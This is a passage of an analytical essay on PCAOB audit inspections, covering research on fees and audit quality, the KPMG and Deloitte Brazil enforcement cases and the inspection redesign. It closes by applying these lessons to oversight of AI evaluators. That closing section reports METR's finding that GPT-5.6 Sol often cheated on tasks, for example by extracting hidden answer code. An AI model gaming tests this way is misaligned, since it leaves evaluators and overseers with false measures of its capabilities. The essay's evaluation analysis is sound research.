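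In a sample of 139 first inspections of small firms, however, Offermanns found that firms with deficiencies employed more professionals afterwards and charged their clients higher fees. The increase in staff makes it less likely that these firms were simply charging a premium for risk.

Fees rose more at audit firms that had faced strong competition and among clients that seemed to care little about audit quality. Firms in that position probably cut corners to keep their prices down, so inspections may have made them do work they should have been doing already. Offermanns adds that the extra work benefits investors only if inspectors and investors want the same things from an audit.

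The two studies may have counted different things, since a firm can hire more people and still give a partner too many clients. Results may also depend on the unit of analysis. Offermanns describes an earlier study by Lennox (2011) that used each small firm's average fee and found no increase after inspections. Offermanns looked at individual clients and could control for more of the differences between them.

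Alam and colleagues report that Vanstraelen and Zou studied small audit firms whose quality control the PCAOB had criticized. Firms that fixed the problems charged higher fees, while firms that let the PCAOB publish the criticisms did not. Higher fees in that study accompanied changes that satisfied the PCAOB, although inspectors may have accepted a new manual as a remedy.

*The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* (2017) compared small and midsize firms that the PCAOB inspects every year with those it inspects every three years. Both fees and reporting quality fell into two tiers, and firms inspected yearly made more rigorous decisions. But the PCAOB inspects firms yearly because they have more public clients, and those firms may be better for other reasons.

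### Whether findings identify poor audits

Restatements depend on the company as well as the auditor, since a careful company can publish accurate accounts even if its audit was careless. An inspection finding concerns only the audit, and experienced auditors typically spend about a week examining the work before making one. For these reasons, Aobdia considers findings an accurate measure of whether the auditor did enough work.

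Critics of inspection suspect that findings are mostly complaints about paperwork. If so, findings should be no more common among companies that later restate than among others. Aobdia's working paper *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* compared findings with the proxies for audit quality that researchers usually use. It covered 3,997 inspected audits from 2003 to 2012, of which 27 percent had findings.

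A restatement raised the probability of a finding by 11 percent. Aobdia apparently means percentage points, since he compares the figure with the 27 percent average. Companies that reported zero or slightly positive profit were 7 percent more likely to have had a deficient audit. Researchers are suspicious of such earnings because managers may have adjusted the accounts to avoid reporting a small loss. Larger discretionary accruals, in either direction, were also associated with more findings, but the effect was only about 2 percent for a typical difference between companies.

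The link between inspection findings and restatements is good evidence that the findings aren't just about paperwork, but it has other possible explanations. A disorganised team may both keep poor records and miss errors, so inspectors could identify bad audits even if they criticised only the records. An inspector who already knows about an error in the accounts also has a reason to look harder at the audit.

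Aobdia found that audits with a going-concern opinion were more likely to have inspection findings. Many researchers would expect the opposite. They often treat these opinions as a sign of a good audit because the auditor was willing to displease the client. The auditors may have done less work because they felt the opinion protected them from lawsuits. Companies close to failure may also keep such poor records that any auditor would struggle.

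Together, the public measures explained only 6 to 15 percent of the likelihood of a finding. Some of the unexplained part is unavoidable, because inspectors read parts of an audit and the public measures describe the whole company. But a researcher who relies on one of these measures may easily miss a real change in auditing, or mistake a change in the company for a change in auditing.

The audit profession questions the inspection findings by comparing them with restatements. NACD, an association of US company directors, published an analysis by the Center for Audit Quality of 4,668 audits inspected between 2009 and 2022. Inspectors considered 1,451 of these audits (31 percent) deficient. Only 37 of the 4,668 were followed by a "Big R" restatement, in which the company has to withdraw and reissue its accounts. Even if all 37 were among the deficient audits, only about one deficient audit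 in 39 was followed by such a restatement.

That ratio would be low even if inspectors were always right. Suppose they correctly identify 300 bad audits out of 1,000, and that 5 percent of companies have a material misstatement before the audit. Good audits catch 80 percent of these misstatements and bad audits catch 40 percent. The bad audits miss 9 of their 15 misstatements, and the good ones miss 7 of their 35. A bad audit is three times as likely to leave a misstatement in the accounts (3 percent against 1 percent), but 97 percent of bad audits still end with correct accounts.

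Aobdia's results suggest that restatements are more common after deficient audits than after other audits. This comparison is a better test of whether the deficiencies were trivial than the restatement rate among deficient audits alone, which can be low even when the deficiencies matter.

Inspectors can change what they look for, so changes in the deficiency rate may be weak evidence about a firm, even if a single finding is useful evidence about one audit. In DeFond and Lennox's sample, the Big Four's deficiency rate for control audits rose almost ninefold in three years, although the firms' adverse opinions suggest that they were getting better at auditing controls. CLS Blue Sky Blog, which describes inspection results and restatements as among the few objective measures of how audit firms perform, reports that the Big Four's overall rate fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 8 percent in 2025.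 That fall likewise need not mean that audits improved.

### Nobody counts the workpapers

Only some of the archival studies have evidence on both effort or price and audit quality.

| Study and comparison | Effort or price | Audit quality |
|---|---|---|
| Aobdia, after a finding | Hours up | Fewer restatements |
| Aobdia, after a clean inspection | Hours down, after two years | Worse, after one year |
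| DeFond and Lennox, higher deficiency rate | Fees up | More adverse opinions where companies deserved them |
| Aobdia, firms with weaker quality control | Hours higher, fees unchanged | Worse |
| Alam and colleagues, after auditing deficiencies | Fees up | Not measured |
| Alam and colleagues, after accounting deficiencies | Fees down | Not measured |
| Blankley and colleagues, small firms with deficiencies | Fees up | Staffing problems remained |
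| Offermanns, small firms with deficiencies | Fees and staff numbers up | Not measured directly |

Audit quality rose after inspection findings or higher deficiency rates in both studies that measured it directly. It should have fallen if documentation had taken so much time from inquiry that auditors missed more misstatements. Only Aobdia's comparison of firms by quality control found more effort alongside worse audits, and it doesn't show that inspections caused either.

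Audit quality could have improved after findings even if some of the extra work was useless. In the invented audit, the team might have spent 300 of the 900 extra hours on tests that caught a misstatement and 600 on memos that nobody needed, or it might have spent all 900 on testing. A researcher would see the same rise in hours and the same fall in restatements in either case.

To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how much auditors wrote, and no public dataset measures the volume of workpapers. Companies disclose audit fees, but the workpapers stay with the audit firm. Even Aobdia's confidential data, which separated hours by staff seniority, don't show how much time a manager spent questioning the growth rate and how much time writing about it. Auditors and inspectors say that files have grown, but archival researchers can't yet measure by how much, or isolate the part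 that was purely defensive.

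## Enforcement cases, deficiency rates and the redesign of inspections

Researchers rarely see workpapers, but enforcement officials can demand them and in a few cases have established who changed a file, when and why. The best-known case started with poor inspection results. In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB looked at 50 KPMG audits and found 23 deficient, or 46 percent, up from 34 percent the year before. KPMG made better results a priority, and some senior people in its national office tried to get them by using stolen information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out what they did in *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), and KPMG admitted the facts.

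### KPMG and the leaked inspection lists

In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. He brought the confidential list of KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year, the areas inspectors would focus on and the criteria for choosing audits. KPMG had already locked all but two of the audit files, so it was too late to change them. Sweet instead told some partners why the PCAOB had picked their audits, which helped them prepare for questions. KPMG had also hired a consultant to predict the next year's selections, and Sweet passed on what he knew of the PCAOB's criteria.

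The next leak came on March 28, 2016, when Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspections leader who had just missed a promotion, phoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients, mostly banks. KPMG had already issued its opinions on them, but this leak was more useful than the previous one because the audit files were still open. Auditors at the time had 45 days after releasing a report to assemble the final file. David Middendorf, who oversaw audit quality at the national office, told three colleagues to use the list to protect KPMG from more criticism by its regulators.

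They chose seven banks from the list and reviewed the teams' audits of the allowance for loan losses, a bank's estimate of how much of its lending it will not recover. Like the growth rate in the goodwill example, the allowance depends on judgment, and inspectors had often criticised KPMG's work on it. Over the next few weeks, national office staff reread the seven files and suggested revisions, and the audit teams decided which to make. To hide the purpose, one partner told the teams that the review was routine follow-up on all 35 banks in a monitoring programme.

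The SEC did not describe the individual edits. Some may have honestly recorded work the teams had done but not written up. None could have made the opinions more reliable, because auditors have to finish the necessary work before they release the report.

The inspection results improved anyway. In 2016 inspectors made no comments on KPMG's audits of general loan-loss allowances. They also chose two of the bank audits as "positive quality events", meaning that they wanted to find out what had made those audits so good. Sweet had reviewed the files for both. After KPMG reported the leak, the PCAOB inspected audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in the allowance work in six.

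If the seven original audits had been as likely to fail as the ten replacements, the chance of all seven passing would have been 0.4⁷, or about 1 in 600. Other factors may have contributed to the gap, though. The seven banks were in a monitoring programme in which the national office helped the audit teams, and the SEC does not say whether the replacements were in it too. Inspectors had also just learned of the leak and may have judged the replacement files more harshly. But the SEC concluded that the revisions substantially improved the results, and the gap is hard to explain without them.

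In February 2017 Wada passed on 47 names, this time while the audits were still under way, so KPMG could have improved the work as well as the files. Sweet tipped off a partner, who suspected the firm had confidential information. The partner's concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB. KPMG later paid a $50 million penalty, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), which also covered cheating on the firm's training exams.

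### Rewriting a closed file in Brazil

On March 8, 2012, the PCAOB gave Deloitte's Brazilian firm ordinary notice that it would inspect the firm's 2010 audit of Gol, an airline, with fieldwork to start on March 26. The partner in charge responded by having colleagues alter a file that the firm should have closed in 2011. They changed 56 workpapers from the audit and 14 from reviews of Gol's quarterly accounts, according to the PCAOB's order, *In the Matter of Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu Auditores Independentes* (2016).

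Some of the changes hid that the auditors had accepted what they understood to be Gol's plan to write off unsupported assets gradually. Others made it look as if the team had considered a particular accounting rule during the audit, when people at the firm had only thought of it months later. For another audit on the inspection list, some CDs of workpapers were missing, so a partner had a manager set back the clock on his computer and burn new ones.

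The firm admitted altering the workpapers and back-dating the CDs. It neither admitted nor denied the findings about what the Gol changes concealed.

Investigators first confronted the partner with evidence of altered documents in October 2015, more than three years after the inspection. By then several people had given sworn testimony that matched the false file. PCAOB (2016) announced an $8 million penalty, its largest at the time, and sanctions against 12 people.

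These cases are unusually good evidence of motive. An auditor who adds a checklist may sincerely think it helps, but changing the file of a 2010 audit in March 2012 cannot improve that audit. The cases don't show how often auditors alter files, however. KPMG's scheme came to light because a partner became suspicious, and at Deloitte Brazil one of the partners who had altered the Gol file secretly recorded a conversation about the cover-up. A careful team that altered one file and kept quiet would probably never appear in an enforcement order.

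Officials also pursue the worst cases, so these two firms are weak evidence about ordinary ones. The week the PCAOB announced the Brazilian case, it announced another involving documents altered for inspectors, as an enforcement official noted in the PCAOB's *Protecting Investors through Enforcement*. We can't calculate a rate from two cases in a week without knowing how many files nobody altered. Hanlon and Shroff's survey of inspectors comes closer to measuring frequency, but it recorded what inspectors suspected. Most defensive auditing is legal, so it wouldn't appear in enforcement cases.

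### From 45 days to 14

The PCAOB has since shortened the period in which KPMG's teams could revise their files. In May 2024 it adopted AS 1000, a standard on auditors' general responsibilities, and cut the time for assembling the final file from 45 days to 14 (PCAOB, 2024). The Board wanted to start inspections sooner and reduce the opportunity for improper changes, according to CFO Dive. Another reason, according to Board member Christina Ho, is that auditors need less time now that their workpapers are electronic (Bramwell, *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*).

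Within the profession, Center for Audit Quality (2023) supported the shorter deadline as long as firms had enough time to prepare for it. By 2019, KPMG already had a stricter policy of locking electronic files within two business days.

A 14-day deadline for closing audit files would have made KPMG's scheme harder. When Wada phoned on March 28, 2016, the firm could still revise files on reports released as early as February 12 under the 45-day rule, but a 14-day rule would have limited it to reports released on or after March 14.

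The shorter deadline would not have stopped the partners in Brazil, who ignored the longer one already in force. To stop them, the firm would have needed software that blocked late changes or recorded them. The electronic dates on some of the altered workpapers eventually helped investigators.

For honest auditors, the deadline mostly changes when they write. A team with two weeks instead of six has to document more of its work before it signs the opinion. If the manager on the packaging audit then finds no reason for the 4 percent growth rate, the team can still test it. But the team will do more of this writing in its busiest weeks, possibly instead of questioning management, so the deadline could improve some audits and harm others.

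The deadline probably had little to do with the sharp fall in deficiencies in the 2025 inspections, because the PCAOB was mostly inspecting audits of 2024 accounts that year. According to CFO Dive, the deadline applied to the larger firms from fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2024, and to smaller firms a year later. For most large companies, the first audit affected was that of their 2025 accounts.

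### Why the Big Four's deficiency rate fell

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate was 26 percent in both the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37 percent in 2023 to 28 percent in 2024 and 5 percent in 2025. KPMG had the highest rate of the four in 2025, at 13 percent, but this was lower than any of the four firms' rates in 2024. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, compiled these figures for CLS Blue Sky Blog.

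Kramer puts the odds that chance explains the latest fall in deficiency rates at 1 in 14,000 for the Big Four together and 1 in 6,000 for EY. EY's deficient audits fell from about 18 to 3, with 64 audits inspected at each firm. An AI model did the calculations and Kramer checked them. A standard two-proportion test gives roughly similar odds.

But such a test assumes that the audits in both years were drawn at random from similar groups. The PCAOB chooses most of them based on risk, and PCAOB (2024), reporting on KPMG's Canadian firm, cautions that the mix of audits and audit areas often changes between years and firms. Easier audits or audit areas could lower the deficiency rate even if neither the auditors nor the inspectors had changed. Kramer wants Congress to ask whether the PCAOB changed its selection process for 2025.

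The firms may also have done better audits. Their results had already been improving, and Kramer calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the deficiency rate down to 14 or 17 percent in 2025, depending on which years he includes. Aobdia found that clients had fewer restatements after a deficient audit, which also suggests that firms can respond to inspections with real improvements. The sharp acceleration in a single year is harder to explain.

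The PCAOB released a staff study of the improvement alongside its 2024 results. It has published none for the much larger improvement in 2025, which Kramer finds suspicious. The missing study is weak evidence, because the SEC had forced the PCAOB to cut its budget and staff, and the smaller staff may not have had time to write one.

Another possibility is that the firms produced better files. KPMG's 2016 results suggest that a firm can get rid of findings in a difficult area without improving the audits. A firm can try something similar legally, without a stolen list. It can have specialists reread files before the partner signs, concentrate on the areas inspectors tend to examine and coach teams for interviews. Some of this would also improve audits, because a specialist who checks the goodwill file for gaps may find that nobody tested the growth rate.

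### The case for a softer regulator

Kramer suspects the regulators. The SEC had replaced all but one member of the PCAOB's board, and in 2026 the law firm King & Spalding told audit firms that there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings successfully. When SEC chairman Paul Atkins announced the new members, he promised "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors", according to CFO Dive. His promise could mean leniency or only fewer complaints about trivial faults.

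Audit firms have two chances to contest a finding before the public sees it. They have 30 days to object to a draft of the inspection report, which the Board can then revise. After the Board issues the final report, firms have another 30 days to ask the SEC for a review.

Kramer noticed that the dates on the latest Big Four reports were unusual. The previous year's reports were all dated February 26, 2025. In 2026, the KPMG and Deloitte reports were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. He thinks the later dates may mean that the Board spent time on objections from PwC and EY. An SEC review seems less likely to him, because the PCAOB would normally have published a redacted report while the review was pending, and it did not.

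EY had the largest fall and the latest date. The PCAOB's chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work there. Kramer asks whether they stayed out of any challenge by the firm, but he has no direct evidence that EY made one.

The dates can explain only part of the fall. KPMG's report was among the first, and its deficiency rate was still lower than any Big Four firm's in 2024. Kramer replies that KPMG and Deloitte may have made objections that the Board found easier to resolve. To cut the combined rate from 14 or 17 percent to 8 percent, the Board would have had to remove the findings on about 15 to 23 of the 256 audits, unless inspectors had been more lenient from the start. The King & Spalding memo came out on July 29, a week after the last report's date, so it can't have prompted these challenges.

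Kramer admits that his theory involves "piling one speculation on top of another", but he considers a sudden, massive improvement at all four firms even more speculative. Continued improvement could still account for a fall to the mid-teens, and some mixture of tidier files, different selections and softer regulation could account for the rest. The public figures aren't enough to separate these effects.

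Kramer suggests that audit committees ask their auditors for any findings that were in the draft report but not the final one, along with the comment forms and the firm's objections. Firms may share these with clients. If the drafts had the same findings as the final reports, the suspicion that the Board or the SEC removed findings would be wrong, although inspectors could still have become more lenient during the inspections.

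### What one restatement in 312 means

The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the profession's own account, appeared a week after the PCAOB released the reports. It presents the lower deficiency rates as meaningful progress, but warns that results may not be representative of a firm's audits or comparable from year to year. The warning is sound, but it also makes the lower rates weak evidence of progress, since the 2024 and 2025 results may not be comparable.

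The Center for Audit Quality adds that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 resulted in a restatement. This supports its point that a deficient audit seldom means wrong accounts. It doesn't show that the deficiencies were trivial, because most accounts would be right even after bad audits. One case is also too few to give a precise rate, and the true share could be as high as about 1.8 percent.

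Restatements also cannot show why the deficiency rate fell. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 3 percent of bad audits and 1 percent of good ones leave a material misstatement in the accounts. Then 312 audits would leave about 4.7 misstatements at a deficiency rate of 26 percent and about 3.6 at a rate of 8 percent. Even if every misstatement led to a restatement, nobody could distinguish a real improvement of that size from luck. The Center for Audit Quality says the number of restatements has been in single digits in recent years, as one would expect whether or not audits improved.

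The Center for Audit Quality also says that deficiencies at the six largest firms fell by 13 percent. It probably means 13 percentage points, since the fall from 20 to 8 percent in Kramer's figures is 12 percentage points, or 60 percent.

The number of audits supports that reading. The PCAOB reviewed over 900 audits in 2024, so the 312 presumably cover only the six largest firms. If the Big Four account for 256 of them, at 64 each, BDO and Grant Thornton account for the other 56. The combined rate would have fallen by 13 points if the rate at those two firms fell by about 18 points. For a relative fall of only 13 percent, the two firms would have needed over 20 more deficient audits out of 56 than the year before, which is unlikely in a year presented as an improvement. KPMG's own 13 percent deficiency rate is a separate figure.

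### QC 1000 and its amendments

Even if inspectors judged every file correctly, they would see only a fraction of each firm's audits. The PCAOB now wants to focus more on how firms control the quality of all their audits. Chairman Logothetis outlined the plan in June 2026 (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). It builds on QC 1000, a standard that requires firms to design quality control procedures and report on them to the PCAOB every year.

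The SEC approved the original quality control standard in September 2024, to replace standards that were decades old (SEC, 2024). The PCAOB then postponed its effective date by a year (CPA Practice Advisor, *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of New Quality Control Standard by One Year*), and on September 9, 2026, it adopted amendments to reduce the cost of complying.

Under the changes listed in PCAOB (2026), firms no longer need an external quality control function, which would have given someone independent of the firm a role in reviewing its system. They may choose the date of their annual evaluation, and they must keep records of the system for five years instead of seven. A firm that finds a fault in one audit has to check others for it only if the fault did or could leave an opinion unsupported or wrong, so a missing signature would not normally require a wider check.

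In the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment*, the chairman said the amendments were narrow and not a retreat. Investors had accepted a delay but warned the PCAOB not to use it as an excuse to weaken the standard. One speaker at the adoption doubted that the PCAOB had made an obvious case for apparently removing the external function, especially at firms with more than 500 public clients, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* (2026).

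The SEC approved the amendments to QC 1000 on November 2, 2026. *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026) describes this as the final go-ahead. QC 1000 takes effect on December 15, 2026. On November 9, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation* (Prickett, 2026) reported no change to that date.

### Fewer files, and some at random

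The new inspections themselves are less settled. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that Logothetis plans to focus less on individual files and more on firms' systems. The details come from *Modernizing PCAOB Inspections*, a discussion draft in the form of PCAOB staff slides. The Board authorised staff to share the slides but has not approved the ideas in them, and staff may revise or withdraw them.

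Under the draft, PCAOB staff would first assess each firm's risks, such as complex clients, high staff turnover, pay incentives or restatements. They would then read the firm's quality control records and test its most important controls, including those on training, workloads and client acceptance. They would still review individual audits, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires, and would use some of these reviews to check whether the firm's controls work in practice.

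For a firm that the PCAOB inspects every year, the draft suggests reviewing 10 to 25 audits if the firm's risks are low and 25 to 60 if they are high, apparently chosen at random. Staff would add other audits selected for their risk, and more to test particular controls. At the smaller firms inspected every three years, the ranges are 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. Staff are still asking whether to set a minimum number and how much of the selection should be random.

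If the PCAOB reported the random selections separately, readers could roughly estimate the deficiency rate across all of a firm's audits. If inspectors found faults in 2 of 25 random audits, the firm's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 26 percent. With 5 faults in 60 audits, the range would be about 3 to 18 percent. Readers could still detect a fall like EY's, but not most differences between firms.

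Random selection would also make it harder for auditors to favour the clients they expect inspectors to choose, as participants in Bhaskar's experiment did. Targeted selections would preserve some of the incentive to do so, since auditors could still expect inspectors to choose a bank with a troubled loan book.

### Separating audit failures from minor faults

PCAOB staff also propose replacing Parts I.A, I.B and I.C of the inspection report with a severity scale. The goodwill examples in this table are invented.

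| Proposed level | Meaning | Goodwill example |
|---|---|---|
| Audit failure, or not independent | The firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion and should do more work, or may not be independent of the client | Nothing shows that anyone tested the growth rate |
| Improvement required | The firm broke the standards significantly, but other evidence makes a material misstatement unlikely | The team used only one forecast, but ten years of sales figures in the file support 4 percent |
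| No or limited improvement required | Any faults are minor, and the file as archived supports the opinion | A reviewer signed the memo but did not date it |

The published report would include significant findings below the level of audit failure, but not the less significant ones that now go into Part I.B. This should give managers less reason to spend time perfecting every page, since a flaw such as an undated signature would no longer lead to public criticism.

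The scale would not solve the harder problem of good work that nobody recorded. If the specialist tested the growth rate but did not document the test, the archived file would not support the opinion, and inspectors could well call this an audit failure. Auditors would still have good reason to document their main judgments for the inspector.

The scale would also make old and new deficiency rates hard to compare. Some findings that now belong in Part I.A would be rated "improvement required" instead. If half of the Big Four's deficient audits in 2025 had moved to that level, their rate of audit failures would have been 4 percent instead of 8, with no change in the audits or in what inspectors found.

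### Writing for inspectors at the level of the firm

Inspecting fewer files should reduce the pressure on individual audit teams. If a large firm has 1,000 public clients and the PCAOB reviews 64 of their audits, the average chance of inspection is 6.4 percent. With the other numbers from the spare-hour example, an hour of documentation is worth 0.0064 to the auditor and an hour of inquiry is worth 0.004. If the PCAOB reviewed 35 audits instead, the hour of documentation would be worth 0.0035, and the auditor would gain more by spending it questioning management. Conscientious auditors might then do better work, while those who had been careful only because they feared inspectors might do worse.

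But the firm's own reviewers read files too. Under the staff draft, the PCAOB could rely partly on the testing done by lower-risk firms, after repeating some of it. Those firms would have a reason to review more audits internally and reward partners for good ratings. If internal reviewers read one file in five and a bad rating hurt the auditor as much as a PCAOB finding, the hour of documentation would be worth 0.02. The auditor would still be writing for a reviewer, though one who knows the firm's methods. Aobdia and Petacchi found some evidence that clients' reporting improved in years when firms inspected their audits internally.

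The people who run the quality control system would have their own records to defend. Staff propose to start with a baseline set, including the firm's risk assessment, a memo on its conclusions and a list of deficiencies and remedies. A firm could use these records to find out why its teams keep accepting management's growth rates, or it could hire people to write memos that impress inspectors. Before the latest amendments, KPMG asked the PCAOB to update its guidance on how inspections would work under QC 1000, so that firms would have time to prepare. The request is reasonable, but firms that know what inspectors want can also tailor their records to it.

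PCAOB staff also want to help firms address criticisms of their quality control. They propose publishing case studies and guidelines for a satisfactory plan, and giving firms informal feedback along the way. Firms may welcome the help, since the PCAOB has taken from four months to three years to decide whether a firm had done enough. However, Patil and colleagues warned that people who know which methods an evaluator approves of may just conform to them. For example, a firm with weak goodwill audits might copy the training plan from a successful case study when its real problem is that managers have too many clients.

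Some controls are harder to fake because they require the firm to give something up, and a memo cannot substitute for that. For example, an inspector can check whether a partner with poor audits lost public clients or pay, how many hours managers worked in February, and whether the firm turned away a client it had no staff to audit. Aobdia found that audits improved most when the PCAOB had also criticised the firm's quality control, which is some evidence that inspecting systems can help.

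KPMG's case shows that the records of a quality control system can mislead. The national office that misused the leaked lists was responsible for the firm's quality control. It disguised the 2016 revisions as part of its monitoring programme for bank audits, which KPMG had promoted as proof that it took audit quality seriously. An inspector who read only the programme's records would have seen experts carefully reviewing difficult estimates.

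Training, which PCAOB staff list among the controls they would probably test, was also open to cheating. The SEC found that KPMG auditors at every level had shared answers to internal exams. Until late 2015, some had also lowered the pass mark by editing a number in the web link to the exam, and 28 of them did this at least four times. Some passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers right. The firm's records would have shown that they had completed the course. An inspector would have needed to question them or look at their audits to find out whether they had learned anything.

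## What inspection against documentation standards could do to AI evaluators

Some AI companies let outside evaluators test what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work before releasing it. If a regulator inspected the evaluators' files as the PCAOB inspects audit files, evaluators would have to choose, as auditors do, whether to spend a spare hour on more testing or on documenting the tests they had already done.

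In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want policymakers to create a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an AI auditor's accreditation. They think financial auditing offers perhaps the richest lessons for AI. Some are warnings, including that auditors can concentrate on procedure and miss deeper problems.

No study appears to have measured whether AI evaluators move effort from testing to paperwork when they expect an inspection. There has been little to study, because the main state laws on AI audits only begin to apply in 2028 and 2029. The evidence from auditing can therefore support only predictions about AI evaluators.

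### Who will check the evaluators

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, companies that train the largest models and have revenues above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These details come from the bill as the Senate passed it in May 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no amendments between that vote and the House's approval six days later.

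The Illinois auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in the safety of such models. The lead auditor must sign the report, a practice that Brundage and colleagues say improved results in financial auditing. But the AI company chooses the auditor, and the fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to the company. The state can ask to see the audit report but has no programme for inspecting the auditor's work.

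To protect secrets, AI companies in Illinois may also stop the auditor from taking notes or copying documents. A PCAOB inspector expects the file to show what evidence the auditor obtained. If an AI auditor reads a safety assessment in the company's office and leaves without a copy or a note, the file can't show much of that evidence. If Illinois later adopts a test like the one in AS 1215, some auditors could fail it because they obeyed their client's rules.

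California comes closer to checking the auditors. SB 813, which the governor approved on September 9, 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants describe their qualifications and methods, so the agency will mainly judge competence. The agency must also have procedures for suspending an organization, under which it must consider inadequate documentation as well as conduct that casts doubt on the organization's competence. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework the first of its kind in the country, but AI companies do not have to hire a designated organization.

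A second California law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), is compulsory for auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may check the internal controls and processes that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors must keep the documentation that supports their results for at least ten years. The agency may investigate an auditor after a complaint and can remove it from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

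An auditor who expects inspection only after a complaint will probably write the most documentation for audits likely to draw one. Those could be audits of dangerous models or audits that criticise clients with good lawyers. If complaints come from criticised clients, an auditor who finds nothing wrong has less need of a thorough file.

An earlier draft of the registry law would have required auditors to describe their methods in enough detail for a third party to assess whether they followed industry standards, and to provide documentation supporting any claims of accuracy. The final law requires auditors to cite the standards they use and describe the basis for such claims.

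Licensed accountants satisfy the law's rules on reports and independence if they follow their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. Accounting firms may well take on some AI evaluation work, and they would bring the habits they learned under PCAOB inspection.

| Law | Who can check the auditor | What they would check |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Nobody routinely; the AI company must hire a competent auditor | Competence |
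| California, SB 813 | A state agency, when it designates or suspends an organisation | Competence, then records and conduct |
| California, AB 1405 | A state agency or the accountancy board, after a complaint | Records, independence and competence |

None of the three laws provides for a routine test of whether an auditor's conclusions were right. An evaluator who only measures a model's abilities may also fall outside both California laws, which define an audit as a check of the controls and processes needed for legal compliance.

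According to Brundage and colleagues' comparison, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more types of risk than the main California and New York laws on AI developers. But listing the risks that developers must manage doesn't determine who checks the evaluators. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it can't force an evaluator to open its files.

Evaluators have also begun to write standards for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends AEF-1 for contracts between evaluators and developers. Brundage and colleagues describe it as the first set of standards for evaluating the most advanced AI. Among other things, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

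### One model and three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which it tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a human would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. A model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people eight hours, though it may finish them much faster.

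GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often, and more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
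|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people 16 hours. It solves four properly, fails two and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40 percent of the time, so its time horizon is probably below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 percent and the horizon is above 16 hours. Discarding the four cheating attempts leaves four successes out of six, or 67 percent, but loses much of the data. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval for the time horizon runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

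Each rule has some merit. A model that steals the answer hasn't done the task, but it may have shown a skill that matters for safety, and the attempt gives little evidence of whether it could have solved the task honestly.

An evaluator could prepare an excellent file for any of these estimates. The file would identify the model version and the tasks, define cheating, list the attempts that reviewers had flagged, and include the calculation. An experienced outsider could follow every step and get the same number. An inspector who checked only the records would pass both a file that reported 11.3 hours and one that reported more than 270.

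AS 1215's rule about keeping contradictory information would help a little, because a team that had calculated all three estimates would have to keep them. But a team that had calculated only one would have no contradictory estimate to keep.

METR published all three and concluded that none was a robust measurement. It then used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. It also concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. An inspector could easily confirm that METR had the benchmark scores on file, but would need to know the field about as well as METR does to decide whether the scores justified the conclusion.

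Inspection could even discourage this kind of candour. An evaluator who says that a measurement isn't robust may seem to be admitting the kind of fault that leads to a Part I.A finding against an auditor. Reporting a single estimate from the usual method would make the work look more complete.

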